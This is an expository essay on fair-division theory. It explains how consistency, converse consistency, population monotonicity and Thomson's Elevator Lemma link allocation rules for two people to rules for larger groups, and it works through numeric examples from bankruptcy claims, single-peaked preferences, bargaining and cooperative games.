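# Do small fair-division problems determine the rule for large ones? Consistency, population monotonicity and related results

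## Allocation rules when the number of people can change

Fair division is the branch of economic theory that studies how to share something among people whose claims or tastes differ. The thing to share may be the money left in a bankrupt firm, the seats of a parliament, a set of dormitory rooms or a stock of goods. Economists in this field mostly look for general rules, which have to work for two creditors as well as for two hundred. The two-person case is much easier to think about, since one can often draw the whole problem on paper. Deciding what is right for two people sometimes settles the larger cases too. Whether it does depends on what there is to divide and, above all, on which conditions link the treatment of small groups to the treatment of large ones.

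### Problems, rules and solutions

A *problem* consists of a set of people, their preferences or claims, and what there is to divide among them. The simplest example is the claims problem, which Barry O'Neill put into mathematical form in 1982. For instance, a firm goes bankrupt with 150 in its accounts, owing 100 to one creditor and 200 to another. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) writes such a problem as a triple (N, c, E), where N is the group of claimants, c is the list of their claims, and E, the endowment, is the amount available, which never exceeds the sum of the claims. An allocation is a list of awards that add up to E, each between zero and the person's claim.

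A *rule* is a function that picks exactly one allocation for every problem in its domain. Suppose 150 is to be divided between two creditors with claims of 100 and 200. The proportional rule divides it in the ratio of the claims, so the creditors get 50 and 100. The constrained equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim, so each creditor gets 75. The constrained equal losses rule equalises what people lose, except that no award falls below zero, so the creditors get 25 and 125. In *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, William Thomson (2014) traces the proportional rule to Aristotle and the other two to Maimonides.

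A *solution* is like a rule but may pick several allocations for one problem. Economists need this looser notion because many fairness criteria rule out some allocations but leave more than one. Thomson (2011) points out in *Consistency and its converse* that, for some kinds of problem, requiring a single allocation is demanding and the central solutions all allow several.

In a *variable-population model*, a rule or solution must cover every finite group that might face a problem. These groups are usually drawn from an infinite list of potential people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A single rule is therefore a family of rules, with a separate one for each group, such as {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {1, 2, 3}, and the definition does not require them to resemble one another.

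### The basic requirements

In this literature, an *axiom* is a property that one may require of a rule or solution. In *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson (2007) divides axioms into "punctual" ones, which apply to each problem separately, and "relational" ones, which compare the choices made in different problems.

Most of the familiar fairness conditions are punctual, meaning that they apply to each problem separately. An allocation is *efficient* if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *No-envy*, which Duncan Foley proposed in 1967, requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own. The *equal-division lower bound* requires that everyone find their share at least as good as an equal share of every good, which is half of each good for two people and a third for three. *Equal treatment of equals* requires that two people with the same claims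 get the same amount or, where preferences matter, that two people with the same preferences get shares they consider equally good.

*Anonymity* is a stronger version of that last idea. If people swap names, their awards swap in the same way and nothing else changes. *Neutrality* is the corresponding requirement for objects. If someone relabels the rooms in a dormitory, the assignment changes only by the relabelling. *Strategy-proofness* means nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. It is relational because it compares what a person gets after a true report with what they get after a false one, but the group stays the same.

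The assumption of *single-peaked preferences* is that each person has a favourite amount and likes an amount less the further it is from that favourite, on either side. For example, a person sharing a workload can have too little work as well as too much. Yves Sprumont studied division under this assumption in 1991. The best-known rule for such problems, the uniform rule, gives everyone their favourite amount, subject to a common ceiling when the favourites add up to more than there is and a common floor when they add up to less.

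### Why small and large problems need a link

None of these requirements prevents a rule from changing its principle when the group grows. A rule could, for example, divide in proportion to claims when there are two claimants, and as equally as the claims allow when there are three or more. The creditors with claims of 100 and 200 then get 50 and 100 out of the 150. If a third creditor arrives with a claim of 1 and the firm still has 150, the newcomer gets 1 and the other two get 74.5 each, so the first creditor gains 24.5 from the arrival of another claimant.

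That is absurd, but the rule does well on the usual tests. It pays out the whole endowment, it is anonymous, it treats equals equally, and no award falls when the endowment grows. This is possible because an axiom that concerns one population at a time places a separate condition on the rule for each number of people. If the proportional rule and the constrained equal awards rule both satisfy such an axiom at every size, so does any rule that uses one of them at some sizes and the other at the rest.

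Thomson's 2011 essay gives a more elaborate example, for the division of several goods among people with ordinary preferences. His hybrid solution picks all efficient allocations when there are two people, and only the efficient and envy-free ones when there are three. For four or more, it picks only the equal-division Walrasian allocations, which people could reach by starting with equal shares of every good and trading at market-clearing prices. Each criterion is respectable on its own, but the combination is hard to defend, and a test applied to one group size at a time cannot detect the problem.

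A *linking axiom* supplies the missing comparison. Two such axioms recur throughout the subject. *Consistency* requires that when some people leave with what they were assigned, those who stay are assigned the same as before. *Population monotonicity* requires that when some people leave with nothing and the resources stay, nobody who remains is worse off. The spliced creditor rule fails both. It violates consistency because, if the creditor with the claim of 1 leaves with the 1, the proportional rule divides the remaining 149 into about 49.7 and 99.3 for the other two, instead of 74.5 each. It violates population monotonicity because, if that creditor leaves with nothing, the first creditor's award drops from 74.5 to 50.

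Thomson's hybrid, on the other hand, is consistent, which shows that a linking axiom excludes only some strange families of choices. If four people hold a Walrasian allocation and one leaves with their goods, the other three still hold a Walrasian allocation of what they jointly have. Every such allocation is efficient and envy-free, so the hybrid selects it. If another person leaves, the remaining pair hold an efficient allocation, which is all the hybrid requires for two people. The argument works because the criteria get stricter as the group gets larger. If the order were reversed, with efficiency alone required for large groups and Walrasian allocations for pairs, consistency would fail, because an efficient allocation for four can leave two of them with a division that no trade from equal shares would produce.

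### Three meanings of "determine"

The question of whether small problems determine large ones can mean at least three things. One is *uniqueness*, whether two rules that agree on small problems must agree on all problems. Another is *existence*, whether a given two-person rule can be extended to larger groups. A third is *transfer*, whether a property that holds for two people also holds for more. The answers can differ, even for the same kind of problem.

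A *consistent extension* of a two-person rule for money claims is a consistent rule for all group sizes that agrees with it on pairs. According to Thomson's 2014 survey, work by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in 1985 implies that there is at most one such extension if the two-person rule is endowment monotonic, meaning that nobody's award falls when there is more to divide. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) proves this in a few lines. If two different lists of awards have the same total, somebody gets more in the first list than in the second, and somebody else gets less. An endowment monotonic rule cannot produce both splits between these two people, because neither person's award can fall when the amount available to the two of them grows. At most one list can therefore agree with the two-person rule for every pair.

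Consistency alone does not guarantee uniqueness when a solution can select several allocations. Thomson's hybrid and the solution that picks all efficient allocations for every group are both consistent and coincide on every two-person problem, but they differ when there are three people. Even determining a single-valued rule may take more axioms than the claims model suggests. *Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture when agents have needs* (2026) proves that two axioms determine a unique rule for two agents, the "folk solution". For larger hierarchies, it discusses two rules that build on this one. Both rely on a consistency axiom for the lowest rank, but each requires different additional axioms.

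The rule for larger groups depends as much on the linking axiom as on the two-person rule. Concede-and-divide, a rule for two claimants, first gives each of them whatever the other does not claim and then splits the rest equally. Its consistent extension to larger groups is the Talmud rule, which Aumann and Maschler introduced. *Allocation under unknown overlaps* (2026) instead uses "resource consistency", which concerns reductions of the resource rather than departures of people. Only one rule satisfies this axiom together with a few basic conditions, and the paper calls it the max-entropy rule. It agrees with concede-and-divide for two claimants but differs from the Talmud rule for larger groups.

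Some rules for two people have no consistent extension to larger groups, even though endowment monotonicity ensures that they have at most one. One such rule is the average of equal awards and equal losses, which gives 50 and 100 in the example with claims of 100 and 200. The average is endowment monotonic, but Thomson proved in 2007 that a weighted average of these two rules for pairs extends consistently only if it always puts all the weight on the same one.

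The term "lifted" comes from Hokari and Thomson's *On properties of division rules lifted by bilateral consistency* (2008). Bilateral consistency requires consistency only when exactly two people stay. A property is lifted if every bilaterally consistent rule that has it for two claimants has it for any number. Equal treatment of equals is the easiest case. Suppose that two of a hundred claimants have equal claims, and the other ninety-eight leave with their awards. By bilateral consistency, the two who stay get the same awards as before. The two-person rule treats them equally, so their original awards were equal. Endowment monotonicity is also lifted. Continuity, anonymity and self-duality (dividing what is available in the same way as what is missing) are not lifted on their own, but Hokari and Thomson show that all three are lifted if the rule is also endowment monotonic.

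Impossibility results for small problems can also extend to larger ones, and this does not always require a linking axiom. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) proves that, on a wide domain of preferences, no efficient and strategy-proof rule meets the equal-division lower bound. The proof is by induction on the number of people. If a rule for n people had all three properties, it could be used to construct a rule for n − 1 people that also had them, which the previous step rules out. The paper also shows that a different set of conditions makes one person a dictator, but that theorem covers only economies with two people.

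Below, we use our own label, *sufficiency theorem*, for any result showing that behaviour on small problems, together with stated axioms, determines a rule or one of its properties on larger problems. Economists state such results as the uniqueness of a consistent extension, as lifting results, or as characterizations, which are theorems that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms.

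### From fixed to variable populations

Most early axiomatic work on allocation assumed a fixed group of people. John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, for instance, was about two people. Comparisons between groups of different sizes first appeared in scattered places. In its discussion of consistency, *On the Axiomatics of Resource Allocation* (Thomson, 2012) cites work as early as Edward Huntington's 1921 paper on apportioning representatives. It also cites a 1965 paper by Morton Davis and Maschler on cooperative games and Michel Balinski and Peyton Young's 1982 book on fair representation.

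Thomson's 1983 paper *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* treats the number of people as a variable, noting that it is usually assumed to be fixed. The paper keeps four familiar axioms (efficiency, anonymity, continuity and invariance to the scale of utility) and adds a monotonicity axiom for changes in the number of people. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues credit Thomson's papers of that year with introducing solidarity axioms for population changes. Their model allows any finite set of natural numbers to be the group of claimants, which is now a standard way to set up a claims problem.

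Some recent work instead keeps the group fixed, on the ground that real groups often do not change. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2025) gives negotiations inside a firm as an example. It studies cooperative games, in which each coalition of players can earn a certain amount and a formula divides the total. Instead of letting players leave, it fixes some players' payoffs and neutralises their contributions. Three versions of this idea single out three known formulas within the class the paper considers, including the Shapley value.

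According to *Who Picks First?* (2026), Coreno and Balbuzanov characterized sports draft rules in 2024 in a model with variable populations, without assuming a picking order for the teams. Their 2026 version takes the order as given and relies on what happens when more objects are available.

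## Consistency: removing people together with their shares

Three colleagues have to share 6 hours of paid work. Their preferences are single-peaked, with favourite amounts of 4, 5 and 1 hours, so there is too little work to give everyone their favourite. Under the uniform rule, the common ceiling that uses up exactly 6 hours is 2.5 hours, so the colleagues get 2.5, 2.5 and 1. If the third colleague does the one hour and leaves, two people and 5 hours remain. When the other two apply the uniform rule again, the ceiling is again 2.5 hours and their shares don't change.

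A rule is consistent if, when some people leave with the shares it gave them, applying it to the problem that remains gives everyone else the same share as before. The uniform rule passes this test whatever the preferences are and whoever leaves.

Let S be a solution, D a problem for a group N, and x an allocation that S picks for D. Suppose a subgroup N′ stays and everyone else leaves with their part of x. The *reduced problem* r(D, N′, x) is the problem that N′ then faces. S is *consistent* if, for every choice of N, D, x and N′, the part of x that belongs to N′ is among the allocations that S picks for r(D, N′, x). A rule picks only one allocation, so a consistent rule must pick exactly that part. *Bilateral consistency* requires this only when N′ has two members.

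The gap between the bilateral version and the full one depends on the problem. For money claims, *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* proves that the two versions are equivalent if the rule is endowment monotonic, following a 1999 result by Youngsub Chun. When some creditors leave with their awards, the old awards of those who stay and the awards the rule would now give them both agree with the two-person rule for every remaining pair. Both lists have the same total, so they are identical by the uniqueness argument in the previous section.

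Bilateral consistency can be much weaker than consistency for solutions that pick several allocations. Thomson's *Fully allocating a commodity among agents with single-peaked preferences* (2014) describes a solution that picks all efficient and envy-free allocations for two people and an almost arbitrary selection of such allocations for every larger group. This solution is bilaterally consistent, but its choices for four people may be unrelated to its choices for three, because bilateral consistency does not compare those two sizes.

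### Criteria that pass and one that fails

Efficiency is consistent. If the people who stay could rearrange their shares so that one of them gained and none lost, the whole group could have made the same change while the others kept their shares, so the original allocation would not have been efficient. No-envy is also consistent, because someone who envies nobody in the full group envies nobody in a part of it.

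The equal-division lower bound is not consistent, as the three colleagues show. Suppose they get 2, 3 and 1 hours. Equal division would give them 2 each. The first colleague has exactly that, the second prefers 3 hours to 2, and the third has their favourite amount, so the allocation meets the bound. It is also efficient, since there are fewer hours than the colleagues want in total and nobody has more than their favourite amount. If the third colleague leaves with 1 hour, the other two have 5 hours between them, and equal division would give them 2.5 each. The first colleague, who has 2 hours and wants 4, would prefer that, so the allocation no longer meets the bound.

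The first colleague envied the second from the start, because 3 hours is closer to 4 than 2 is. The lower bound did not rule this out in the group of three. With two people, as Thomson notes, any allocation that meets the bound is envy-free, but with three or more this need not hold. The bound is therefore more lenient in this respect for larger groups, which is the opposite of what consistency needs.

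The change in equal division when people leave does not fully explain the failure. As Thomson (2011) points out, equal-division Walrasian allocations also start from equal shares, yet they are consistent. Suppose three people divide 12 apples and 12 pears, and both fruits have a price of 1. An equal share is 4 apples and 4 pears, worth 8. With that budget, the three people buy 6 apples and 2 pears, 5 apples and 3 pears, and 1 apple and 7 pears. If the third person leaves, 11 apples and 5 pears remain, and an equal share becomes 5.5 apples and 2.5 pears, which is still worth 8. The two who stay can afford exactly what they could before, so their old bundles are still their best choices.

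The smaller economy may also have other market-clearing prices, and with them other Walrasian allocations. The solution is still consistent, because consistency only requires the old allocation to be one of those the solution picks.

### Why consistency does not carry solutions upward

Thomson's hybrid showed that a consistent solution can agree with another on all pairs but differ from it for three people. This is possible because consistency restricts which allocations a solution may pick for a large group but never requires it to pick a particular one. A consistent solution can reject an allocation even when every part of it is acceptable for the people concerned.

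If each of the three colleagues judges an amount only by its distance from their favourite amount, the efficient and envy-free allocations of the 6 hours give the first two colleagues t hours each and the third 6 − 2t, where t can be anything from 2.5 to 3. They range from (2.5, 2.5, 1), the uniform allocation, to (3, 3, 0). A consistent solution can pick all efficient and envy-free allocations at every group size, or all of them for pairs and only the uniform allocation for larger groups.

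Thomson describes exactly how much freedom there is in this setting. A solution that picks only efficient and envy-free allocations and satisfies a mild continuity condition on the amount available is consistent only if it can be built up one group size at a time. The construction starts with a solution for pairs that always includes the uniform allocation. For three people, the solution can select any of the allocations whose two-person parts it already accepts, as long as it includes the uniform allocation and continuity holds. The same step is repeated for four people, using the three-person parts, and so on. The choices made for smaller groups therefore limit the choice at each new size but do not determine it.

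This freedom disappears if a solution has to pick a single allocation. Thomson credits Nir Dagan with proving in 1996 that the uniform rule is the only bilaterally consistent rule that always picks an efficient and envy-free allocation. If a solution can pick several allocations, inferring its choices for large groups from its choices for small ones requires a further condition, such as converse consistency, which requires the solution to choose an allocation for the whole group if it chooses the corresponding part for every pair.

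### Minimal consistent enlargements

Thomson (1994), in *Consistent extensions*, introduced a way to determine how much must be added to an inconsistent solution to make it consistent. The allocations common to any number of consistent solutions also form a consistent solution, provided there is at least one for every problem. In most models, the solution that accepts every feasible allocation is consistent, so any solution S is contained in at least one consistent solution. The *minimal consistent enlargement* of S consists of the allocations that belong to every consistent solution containing S.

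For goods that people simply take with them, one can find it more directly by taking every division S picks for larger groups, letting some people leave with their shares, and adding what the others still hold to S's choices for that smaller group.

The enlargement can add a great deal. For example, the solution that requires efficiency and the equal-division lower bound does not let the first two colleagues split 5 hours into 1 and 4, because an equal share is 2.5 and the split violates the bound. If six people whose favourite amount is half an hour join them, with 3 more hours of work, there are eight people and 8 hours, so an equal share is 1. Giving each newcomer half an hour and the two colleagues 1 and 4 hours is then efficient and meets the bound. When the newcomers leave with their half-hours, the split of 1 and 4 remains, so the enlargement has to include it.

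With enough newcomers who want little enough, the same construction works for any efficient split that gives both colleagues something, so the enlargement is essentially the set of all efficient allocations, apart from some extreme ones. Thomson concludes that in this case "the price of consistency is quite high", because making the solution consistent removes all of its distributional requirements.

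Instead of enlarging a solution, one can shrink it to the largest consistent solution inside it, if there is one. Thomson does this for the equal-division lower bound with several goods, while also requiring that the solution remain valid when every person is copied the same number of times and the resources grow in proportion. The result is a strong form of no-envy, in which nobody prefers to their own bundle another person's bundle or any mixture of people's bundles, such as half of one and half of another. In 2017, Paula Jaramillo applied minimal enlargements to two procedures for assigning pupils to schools, immediate acceptance and top trading cycles.

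### What remains in other kinds of problem

When people are dividing hours of work or baskets of fruit, it is obvious what those who leave take with them and what remains. In other models the economist has to decide this, and the decision affects which solutions are consistent.

In bargaining theory, a problem is a set of feasible lists of utilities, with one number for each person. When someone leaves with a promised utility, the others choose among the lists that give that person exactly that amount. The *Nash solution* maximises the product of utilities and is consistent. If a list maximises the product for three people, its first two numbers must have the largest product available when the third is fixed. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* picks the highest feasible utilities that are in proportion to the most each person could get. It is not consistent. Suppose that each of three people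 can get at most 10, that the three together can get at most 15, and that the first and third together can get at most 11. Both solutions pick (5, 5, 5). When the third person leaves with 5, the other two can share 10, but the first can now get at most 6, while the second can still get 10. The Nash solution still gives 5 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the 10 in the ratio of 6 to 10, giving them 3.75 and 6.25.

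The problem left behind when a person departs depends on whether they are guaranteed specific goods or only a level of utility. Suppose the departing person has two apples but would be just as happy with two pears. If they are guaranteed only that level of utility, those who stay may keep the apples and hand over pears instead, which gives them more options than they would have if the apples were gone. The remaining problem is then no longer a simple division of a fixed stock, and consistency, in its usual form, requires nothing of a solution when the reduced problem falls outside the solution's domain.

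Tadenuma and Thomson (1991), in *No-Envy and Consistency in Economies with Indivisible Goods*, apply the consistency test to objects such as houses. When people leave with their objects, the preferences of those who stay may or may not still cover those objects. The choice matters for *egalitarian equivalence* but not for no-envy. Egalitarian equivalence requires some reference bundle that everyone considers exactly as good as their own. If that bundle contains a house that a departing person takes, and the others' preferences no longer cover the house, they cannot compare the bundle with their own. According to Thomson, egalitarian equivalence is consistent if preferences still cover the departed objects and inconsistent if they don't.

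The accounting is difficult when everyone already owns something, because the original holdings of those who stay may not add up to their shares. If someone came with 3 apples and leaves with 3 pears, the others' original holdings contain 3 fewer apples and 3 more pears than their shares. Thomson describes two remedies. One spreads the difference equally over those who stay, although this can leave somebody with a negative holding. The other records the difference as a separate "gap" in the description of the problem.

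The choice matters most for cooperative (or coalitional) games, because players who have left may still be available as partners. Suppose player 1 owns a left glove, players 2 and 3 own a right glove each, and a pair sells for 6. The *Shapley value* gives each player the average of what they add when the players arrive in random order, which is 4, 1 and 1. If player 3 leaves with 1, the other two have 5 to divide, but we must still decide what each could earn alone, and whether that includes earnings from partnering with player 3.

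Under one answer, *complement consistency*, every remaining coalition works with all the departed and pays them what they were promised. Player 1 can pair up with player 3, pay 1 and keep 5, while player 2 has to pay 1 for a useless partner. *Max-consistency*, which goes back to Davis and Maschler, lets the coalition choose which of the departed to work with, so player 2 declines. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed that the departed receive what the solution itself would give them in the smaller game made up of the coalition and the departed. For two players, the Shapley value gives each player what they could earn alone plus half of the surplus. In the game between players 1 and 3 that is 3 each, so player 1 keeps 3.

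| How the departed player takes part | Player 1 alone | Player 2 alone | Both together | Shapley value for players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement consistency | 5 | −1 | 5 | 5.5 and −0.5 |
| Max-consistency | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 and 0 |
| Hart and Mas-Colell | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 and 1 |

Only the last row reproduces the original payoffs. Thomson reports that the Shapley value does not, in general, satisfy either complement consistency or max-consistency. The *core*, which contains the payoff lists that no coalition could improve on by itself, satisfies both. The *prenucleolus*, which minimizes the greatest dissatisfaction of any coalition, then the next greatest, and so on, satisfies only max-consistency.

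The Shapley value and the prenucleolus give the same answer in every two-player game, but for the three glove owners the prenucleolus is 6, 0 and 0. So fixing the two-player rule and requiring consistency can still lead to different formulas, depending on how the departure is described. The formulas do not always differ. In *convex games*, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. For these games, *Axiomatizations of Dutta-Ray's egalitarian solution on the domain of convex games* credits Bhaskar Dutta with showing in 1990 that a particular egalitarian two-player rule leads to the same solution under either the Davis–Maschler or the Hart–Mas-Colell version of consistency.

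*Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) keeps the group fixed, as Funaki and colleagues do, rather than removing players. The usual proofs do not carry over directly because they rely on the number of players changing.

### What consistency expresses

Economists agree on the definition of consistency but not on why anyone should want it. One modest reason is robustness, meaning that a liquidator who has paid half of the creditors and recalculates the remaining payments should get the same amounts as before. Thomson calls an equivalent condition for rules flexibility and traces it to Balinski and Young. It requires that if some people pool their shares and divide them again by the same rule, the result is still what the rule picks for the whole group.

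Balinski and Young made a larger claim in their 1982 book, that "every part of a fair division should be fair". But someone who thinks fairness means getting at least an equal share will say that the division that gave the colleagues 2, 3 and 1 hours was fair for three people and is not fair for two, because an equal share depends on how many people there are and on what they have to divide. The claim rules this view out without giving a reason. It also doesn't explain why the whole division was fair to begin with. A consistent rule that favours someone in the whole group will favour them in the parts too.

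Other writers have therefore denied that consistency has anything to do with fairness and have treated it as an operational principle. In a 2012 article, Thomson disputes both the fairness arguments and the operational readings that others had offered, though he finds one sense in which an operational reading can work. He proposes that consistency comes from *solidarity* combined with some efficiency. Solidarity means that when circumstances change and none of the people concerned is responsible, they should all gain or all lose. Here the change is that others leave with the shares the rule gave them.

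When money is being divided, the people who stay have the same total as before, so if one of them gets more, another must get less. Under solidarity this cannot happen, so nobody's award can change, which is what consistency requires. The spliced creditor rule of the previous section violates solidarity because when the smallest creditor leaves, one of the remaining awards falls and the other rises.

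When preferences matter, the argument also needs efficiency. If nobody who stayed were worse off after the recalculation and somebody were better off, the old division would have been inefficient. If nobody were better off and somebody were worse off, the new division would be inefficient. The only possibility left is that everyone is exactly as well off as before. With several goods, this is slightly weaker than consistency, because people can be equally happy with different bundles.

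I find this more convincing than the slogan, but one objection is that some dictatorial rules are consistent. If the colleagues choose in a fixed order, each taking as much of their favourite amount as is still available, they get 4, 2 and 0 hours, which is unfair to the third. If the first leaves with 4, the second still takes the remaining 2, and if the third leaves with nothing, the other two still get 4 and 2.

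One reply uses Thomson's solidarity account, which treats consistency as a requirement about how a change affects people. The priority rule treats everyone who remains alike in that respect, since none of them gains or loses when someone leaves with their share. Another axiom, such as equal treatment of equals, is needed to exclude favouritism, and even that axiom doesn't exclude all of it. A rule could satisfy it by giving all the money to the creditor with the largest claim, up to the full claim, then moving on to the next largest, and dividing equally only among creditors with equal claims. Few people would conclude from this that equal treatment of equals has nothing to do with fairness.

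## From pairs to groups: converse consistency and the Elevator Lemma

Suppose an accountant wants to know whether a list of payments to 200 creditors follows the proportional rule. The accountant can take two creditors at a time, add up what they received, and check whether the proportional rule would have divided that sum the same way. If every pair passes, all the creditors have received the same fraction of their claims, so the whole list is proportional.

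Let x be any feasible allocation for any problem D with group N. *Converse consistency* requires a solution S to pick x for D if, for every pair N′ in N, S picks the pair's part of x in the reduced problem r(D, N′, x).

Thomson finds converse consistency less compelling than consistency as an ethical requirement, but useful for computation, because two-person problems are usually easier to solve. It only helps to check an allocation someone has already proposed, and this can take many checks, since 200 creditors form 19,900 pairs. Sometimes a smaller set of pairs is enough. Under the proportional rule, the accountant can compare each creditor with the next one on the list, which takes 199 comparisons.

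We could require every smaller group to pass, not just every pair, before approving an allocation. Thomson notes that this makes no difference for fair division. If all pairs pass, this version of the condition implies that all groups of three pass, then all groups of four, and so on up to the whole group. In a few models, pairs are too small to be informative. When men and women are matched one to one, a couple on their own have nothing to decide, so the test has to start with two men and two women.

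### Criteria that one can check in pairs

No-envy is conversely consistent because envy involves only two people. If someone in a large group prefers another person's share to their own, the two keep their shares when considered as a pair, so the pair also violates no-envy.

The core of a cooperative game is a less obvious case because it concerns coalitions of every size. Under max-consistency, players who have left remain available as partners at their promised payoffs. If some coalition could earn more than its members now receive, consider the game between one of its members and a player outside it. The member can hire the rest of the coalition at their promised payoffs and keep more than their own current payoff, so the pair's current payoffs are not in the core of their game. If every pair's payoffs are in the core of their game, then no such coalition exists. The Shapley payoffs of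 the three glove owners fail this test for players 1 and 2 because player 1 would do better by hiring player 3.

This works because two players can still cooperate with the others. But when people divide goods and those who leave take their share with them, the remaining pair can trade only its own goods.

### A trade that needs three people

Three people each hold 2 units of money and one object: a, b and c respectively. The table shows how much money each person would need with each object to be exactly as well off as now.

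| | With a | With b | With c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (holds a) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 2 (holds b) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Person 3 (holds c) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

If persons 1 and 2 swap objects, then to be as well off as before, person 1 needs 4 units of money with b and person 2 needs 1 with a. They need 5 in total but have only 4. The same is true of the other two pairs, because in every swap one person gets the object they like best and the other gets the one they like least. So no pair can gain by trading. But if person 1 takes c, person 2 takes a and person 3 takes b, each needs only 1 unit. They have 2 each, so all three gain.

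Efficiency is therefore not conversely consistent in this model, which Thomson uses as his example. Checking pairs for envy gets around the problem, because Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1983 that every envy-free allocation is efficient when each person gets one object and some money. In the original holdings, each person envies another. Person 1 would rather have c and 2 units of money than a and 2 units, and the same is true of the others by rotation. Checking pairs for envy would have revealed this, although checking them for gains from trade revealed nothing.

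With divisible goods, efficiency within every pair can guarantee efficiency for the whole group. Suppose preferences are smooth, so that each person has a single rate at which they would just be willing to trade a little of one good for a little of another. If two people hold both goods and cannot gain by trading, their rates must be equal. So if everyone holds some of every good and no pair can gain, everyone has the same rates. Under the usual convexity assumption, no larger group can gain either.

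It matters that people hold some of the same goods. If one person has only apples and wants pears, another has only pears and wants plums, and a third has only plums and wants apples, no two of them can gain by trading, however smooth their preferences are. In *Pairwise, t-Wise, and Pareto Optimalities*, Goldman and Starr (1982) call an allocation t-wise optimal if no group of t traders can gain by reallocating what they hold, and they look for conditions under which this implies efficiency for everyone. The conditions generally require enough overlap in the goods people hold for a common set of prices to exist.

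An efficient allocation can still fail fairness criteria based on equal division. Suppose three people divide 8 apples and 8 pears. Each wants the two fruits in a fixed ratio and has no use for extra fruit of one kind. The first person receives 1 apple and 5 pears, the second receives 2 of each, and the third receives 5 apples and 1 pear, so each gets the ratio they want.

If an apple costs 3 and a pear costs 1, the first two bundles are both worth 8, so the allocation is equal-division Walrasian for this pair. The same is true of the last two people at prices of 1 and 3, and of the first and third at equal prices. But no single set of prices gives all three bundles the same value, so the allocation is not equal-division Walrasian for the group. It also violates the equal-division lower bound, because the second person would prefer an equal share of the total, which is 2⅔ of each fruit.

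According to Thomson, the equal-division Walrasian solution becomes conversely consistent if preferences are smooth and everyone holds some of every good, but no natural restriction on preferences makes the lower bound conversely consistent. Egalitarian equivalence is not conversely consistent either, because each pair may have a reference bundle that both members consider as good as their own, even when no single reference bundle meets this condition for everyone.

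### Neither property implies the other

The Nash bargaining solution is consistent, as the previous section showed, but not conversely consistent. Suppose three people can have utilities (3, 3, 3), (4, 2, 4) or any mixture of the two, and can always settle for less. If the third person keeps 3, the first two can move towards 4 and 2, but their total stays at 6, so the product of their utilities is largest at 3 and 3. The same holds for the last two people if the first keeps 3. If the second person keeps 3, the other two cannot get more than 3 each. The Nash solution therefore picks 3 and 3 for every pair. For the whole group, however, it picks (4, 2, 4), because 4 × 2 × 4 is 32 and 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. The failure depends on the sharp corner at (3, 3, 3), and it disappears when the boundary of the feasible set is smooth.

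The egalitarian bargaining solution, which gives everyone the same utility and makes it as high as possible, is conversely consistent. If every pair passes, everyone has the same utility. If everyone could have more, then any two people could have more while the others kept what they had, and that pair would have failed. But the solution is not consistent. Suppose the first two people can share 4 in any way they like, while the third can never get more than 1. The solution gives everyone 1. Once the third leaves with 1, the solution gives the other two 2 each.

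Both solutions pick a single outcome for every problem, so requiring a single outcome doesn't create a general connection between the two properties.

### The Elevator Lemma

Together, the two properties make it possible to compare solutions for any number of people by looking only at pairs. Thomson's *Elevator Lemma* concerns two solutions, S and S′, and has three hypotheses:

1. For two people, S′ picks every allocation that S picks.
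2. S is consistent.
3. S′ is conversely consistent.

The conclusion is that S′ picks every allocation that S picks, for every group size.

To prove the lemma, take any group and any allocation x that S picks for it. Because S is consistent, it also picks each pair's part of x in the problem the pair faces when everyone else has left. By the first hypothesis, S′ picks these parts too. Because S′ is conversely consistent, it picks x for the whole group.

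Thomson imagines a building in which each floor holds the problems with a given number of people. Consistency is the "down" button, and converse consistency is the "up" button. We compare S and S′ on the second floor. The ride down goes straight there, so bilateral consistency is enough. The building has no first floor because we usually learn nothing from one-person problems. The theory of strategic games is an exception, because economists want to relate the behaviour of many players to how one person makes a decision.

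The conclusion can fail without the second hypothesis. For two people, the equal-division lower bound implies no-envy because, under the usual assumptions on preferences, anyone who prefers the other's share to their own also prefers the halfway point, an equal share, to their own. No-envy is conversely consistent, but the lower bound is not consistent. The implication fails for three people, as in the example of the colleagues with 2, 3 and 1 hours.

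The third hypothesis is also necessary. The solution that picks all efficient allocations is consistent and agrees with Thomson's hybrid on pairs, but for three people the hybrid excludes some efficient allocations. This is possible because the hybrid is not conversely consistent.

When all the lemma's hypotheses hold, any consistent solution that meets the equal-division lower bound for just two people must be envy-free for every number of people. When hours are divided among people with single-peaked preferences, Dagan's theorem then implies that the uniform rule is the only consistent rule that is efficient and meets the lower bound.

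### When agreement on pairs is enough

If two solutions agree on pairs and each is both consistent and conversely consistent, they agree everywhere, because the lemma applies in both directions. For rules, which pick exactly one allocation, it is enough that one is bilaterally consistent and the other is conversely consistent. By the lemma, the first rule's choice is among the second's, and since the second also picks only one allocation, the two choices are the same.

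Thomson uses this repeatedly to extend theorems about two claimants. For example, suppose that each of two claimants must get at least half the endowment, or their full claim if that is less. If both claims are at least half the endowment, each claimant gets half. Otherwise the smaller claimant gets their full claim and the other gets the rest. This is the constrained equal awards rule, which is conversely consistent for any number of claimants, so it is the only bilaterally consistent rule that meets the requirement for pairs. The same method leads from concede-and-divide to the Talmud rule.

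For money claims, converse consistency often follows from other properties. Any rule that is endowment monotonic and bilaterally consistent is also conversely consistent. To see why, suppose some list of awards passes the test for every pair. The list that the rule picks passes too, by bilateral consistency. We saw in the first section that at most one list with a given total can pass, so the two lists are the same.

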